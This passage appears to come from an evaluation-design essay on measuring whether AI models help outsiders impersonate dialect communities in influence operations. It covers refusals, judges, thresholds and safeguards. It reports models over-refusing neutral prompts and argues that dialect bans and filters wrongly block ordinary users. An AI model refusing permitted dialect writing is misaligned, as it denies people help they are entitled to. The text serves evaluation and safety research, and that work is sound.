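A model that refuses a task may look as if it can't do it. Suppose outsiders' posts pass 62 per cent of the time when a model helps write them, but the model refuses 30 per cent of requests. In those cases the outsiders use ordinary tools and pass 35 per cent of the time, so their overall pass rate is about 54 per cent. The 54 per cent figure shows what the released product allows, while a forecast of what the model could do without safeguards needs the 62 per cent figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that testing a model's full ability may require special access to a version without safeguards.

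Refusals also vary between communities for reasons unrelated to skill. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. A tester who doesn't count refusals separately might conclude that the model is better at imitating Swahili speakers than Black Americans.

Outsiders may need practice before they get much out of a model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial by Active Site in which 153 beginners did laboratory tasks for up to eight weeks, with or without language models. Forty per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them see why an experiment had gone wrong. A two-hour writing session would underestimate what an operator could do after six months in the job.

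The outsiders should be trained to use AI tools and then write in several rounds, seeing the judges' reactions after each one. A real operator would get similar feedback from any replies. If the pass rate is still rising in the last round, the final rate is only a lower limit on how often outsiders could pass with more practice.

A company may update the model during a long test. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen the same model begin to refuse more requests. Testers should get access to a fixed version and record its settings.

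### Judges who suspect too much or disagree

People who know they are in a test look for fakes, and their expectations can affect their answers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which the label on a text, human or AI, influenced ratings more than the text itself. It also shows how much the choice of judges matters. Five people who used language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles, while participants in a Japanese survey recognised human text as human only 31.5 per cent of the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but judges who are good at recognising AI text might reject a post because it reads as AI-written, even when its slang is perfect.

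The testers could randomly divide the judges into two groups and tell only the first that some of the writers are outsiders. The second group would agree beforehand to a study that doesn't reveal its full purpose, say which posts they would reply to and what they think each writer is like, and learn the purpose at the end. If the second group seldom mentions that a writer seems foreign, ordinary readers probably wouldn't notice either. Judges who see outsiders in half the posts will also be more alert than readers who see one in a thousand, so some sets of posts should contain very few outsiders.

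An average can also hide disagreements within a community. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had three native speakers judge whether real tweets in the dialect sounded natural, and all three agreed on 87 per cent of them. People of different ages or from different neighbourhoods could easily disagree more. In the worked example, the pass rate of 62 per cent could come from older judges who accept 80 per cent of the posts and teenagers who accept 44 per cent. For a persona that claims to be a teenager, the relevant figure is 44 per cent.

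### Copied text and automated judges

A model may pass by copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), one model reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples it was supposed to imitate. The testers should search every group's texts for copied passages, because a model that only repeats members' posts won't be much help when somebody asks a new question. They shouldn't disqualify a text for copying, though, since real operators copy too.

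Models are faster judges than people, but they can be biased against the dialect they are judging. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, five of six models, given the beginning of a tweet in the dialect and two ways to continue it, preferred the one in standard English. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most models rated Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch, in line with stereotypes, especially about social class. A model with these biases might reject a genuine post because it is too colloquial, or accept a caricature because it fits the stereotype.

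An automated judge may also rely on evidence that a neighbour would never notice. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models could tell from one text whether a person or an AI had written it. Their explanations mentioned formatting as well as language errors typical of non-native writers. Using another company's model as the judge would help only if its training text left it with different gaps in knowledge from the model being tested. For example, neither model may know a word that Belfast teenagers started using last month.

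A model can still sort drafts or search for copied text. Before using it in place of any human judge, testers should compare its answers with members' answers separately for each group of writers, because its answers could match theirs on posts by unaided outsiders but not on posts written by a similar model.

### Thresholds

Before it sees the data, the company should decide what it will do in response to each possible result and ask experts to predict the results. In the biology trial, the models did not significantly increase success across the three core tasks combined. Because experts had recorded their forecasts, the researchers could show that this surprised most of them.

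The thresholds in the next table are a starting point for discussion, since no research has established the pass rate at which an influence operation becomes harmful.

| Result | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The interval for uplift includes zero, or d′ stays above 1 in conversations | Repeat the test with later models |
| The model closes at least half of the gap on single posts, but judges still recognise most accounts or conversations as fake | Watch for misuse and brief platforms |
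| The model closes at least 80 per cent of the gap and d′ is below 0.3 on whole accounts and in conversations, in two or more communities | Have tested safeguards in place before release |

If the worked example came only from single posts, it would meet half of the condition in the second row, and the tester would need the other tasks to tell whether it belongs there. Results that fall between the rows will also need judgment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against treating such a study as a simple go/no-go decision and recommends combining the numbers with observations of how people used the AI. For example, if most of the uplift came from understanding members' replies, a safeguard against generated slang would achieve little.

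Uplift from AI should count for less where operators can easily hire a local. To measure how easy this is, testers could offer to pay a few members of the culture to write for a persona, then record the cost per accepted post and how many people refuse once they learn what the job involves.

The test also has to keep up with new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. Single posts are cheap enough for a quick test. Four groups of 400 posts, with six judgments per post, would require 9,600 judgments. At 20 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour, the judging would cost about $800. Recruiting the outsiders, running month-long accounts and holding live conversations would cost far more.

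### Safe handling

The accounts and conversations should stay in a closed forum whose members have all agreed to take part. Posting them on a public network would be more realistic, but it would deceive people who hadn't consented, and a successful persona might keep attracting replies after the test ended.

Some of the test material could help a real operator, especially the judges' reasons, because they are corrections from the people the operator wants to fool. The testers shouldn't publish those reasons, the best prompts or the most convincing accounts. They should also keep all the test material out of training data, since a model trained on the challenges would score higher the next time without having improved in general.

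Withholding details of an evaluation makes its results harder to interpret. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies' reports often don't show whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Testers can publish the time limits, the tools, the model version, the numbers of writers and judges, and the pass rates with their intervals without helping anyone imitate a community. An independent group, such as a government institute, could check the withheld details in private.

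Members also need a way to withdraw their posts, and the community should see how the testers describe it. A headline such as "AI can now fool Belfast" might make locals suspicious of each other, and newcomers with unusual accents or phrasing would probably suffer most.

### Responding to a high score

Making the model refuse to write in a community's dialect would harm the people who speak it. A student in Belfast may want a message to sound like herself, and a novelist may need dialogue in the dialect. A ban would also take away the choice that many Black Americans in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues wanted.

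Basoah and colleagues found a preference for an assistant that speaks standard English. Someone with that preference can still want its help with a text message in dialect, so the finding doesn't justify banning such help.

Filters also handle dialect badly. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter flagged harmless prompts in African American English as toxic, while another missed harmful content in the same dialect. A rule based on what users say about themselves has similar problems, because it would penalise members who are open about who they are. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but less often when the request was in dialect.

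Base rates are another reason to avoid a ban. Suppose 50 of 100,000 requests for Belfast English come from operators, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would stop 45 requests from operators and about 5,000 from everyone else. The operators could then switch to an openly available model.

A company can do more by looking for signs of deception than by restricting dialect. A user who writes in the voices of twelve people from Belfast, gives them biographies and pastes in strangers' replies gives more reason for suspicion than any single request for slang, though a novelist might do some of this too. The company could have a person review such accounts before banning anyone, and share confirmed cases with the platforms where the personas post. METR recommends building safeguards before a test shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use gives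 developers time to reduce false refusals.

Communities can also use the results. If judges accept most single posts by outsiders but identify the outsiders in conversation, the moderators of a residents' group could talk to new members before letting them post. They would have to do it kindly, because someone who has just moved to the area might not know local details, such as the name of the corner shop, either.
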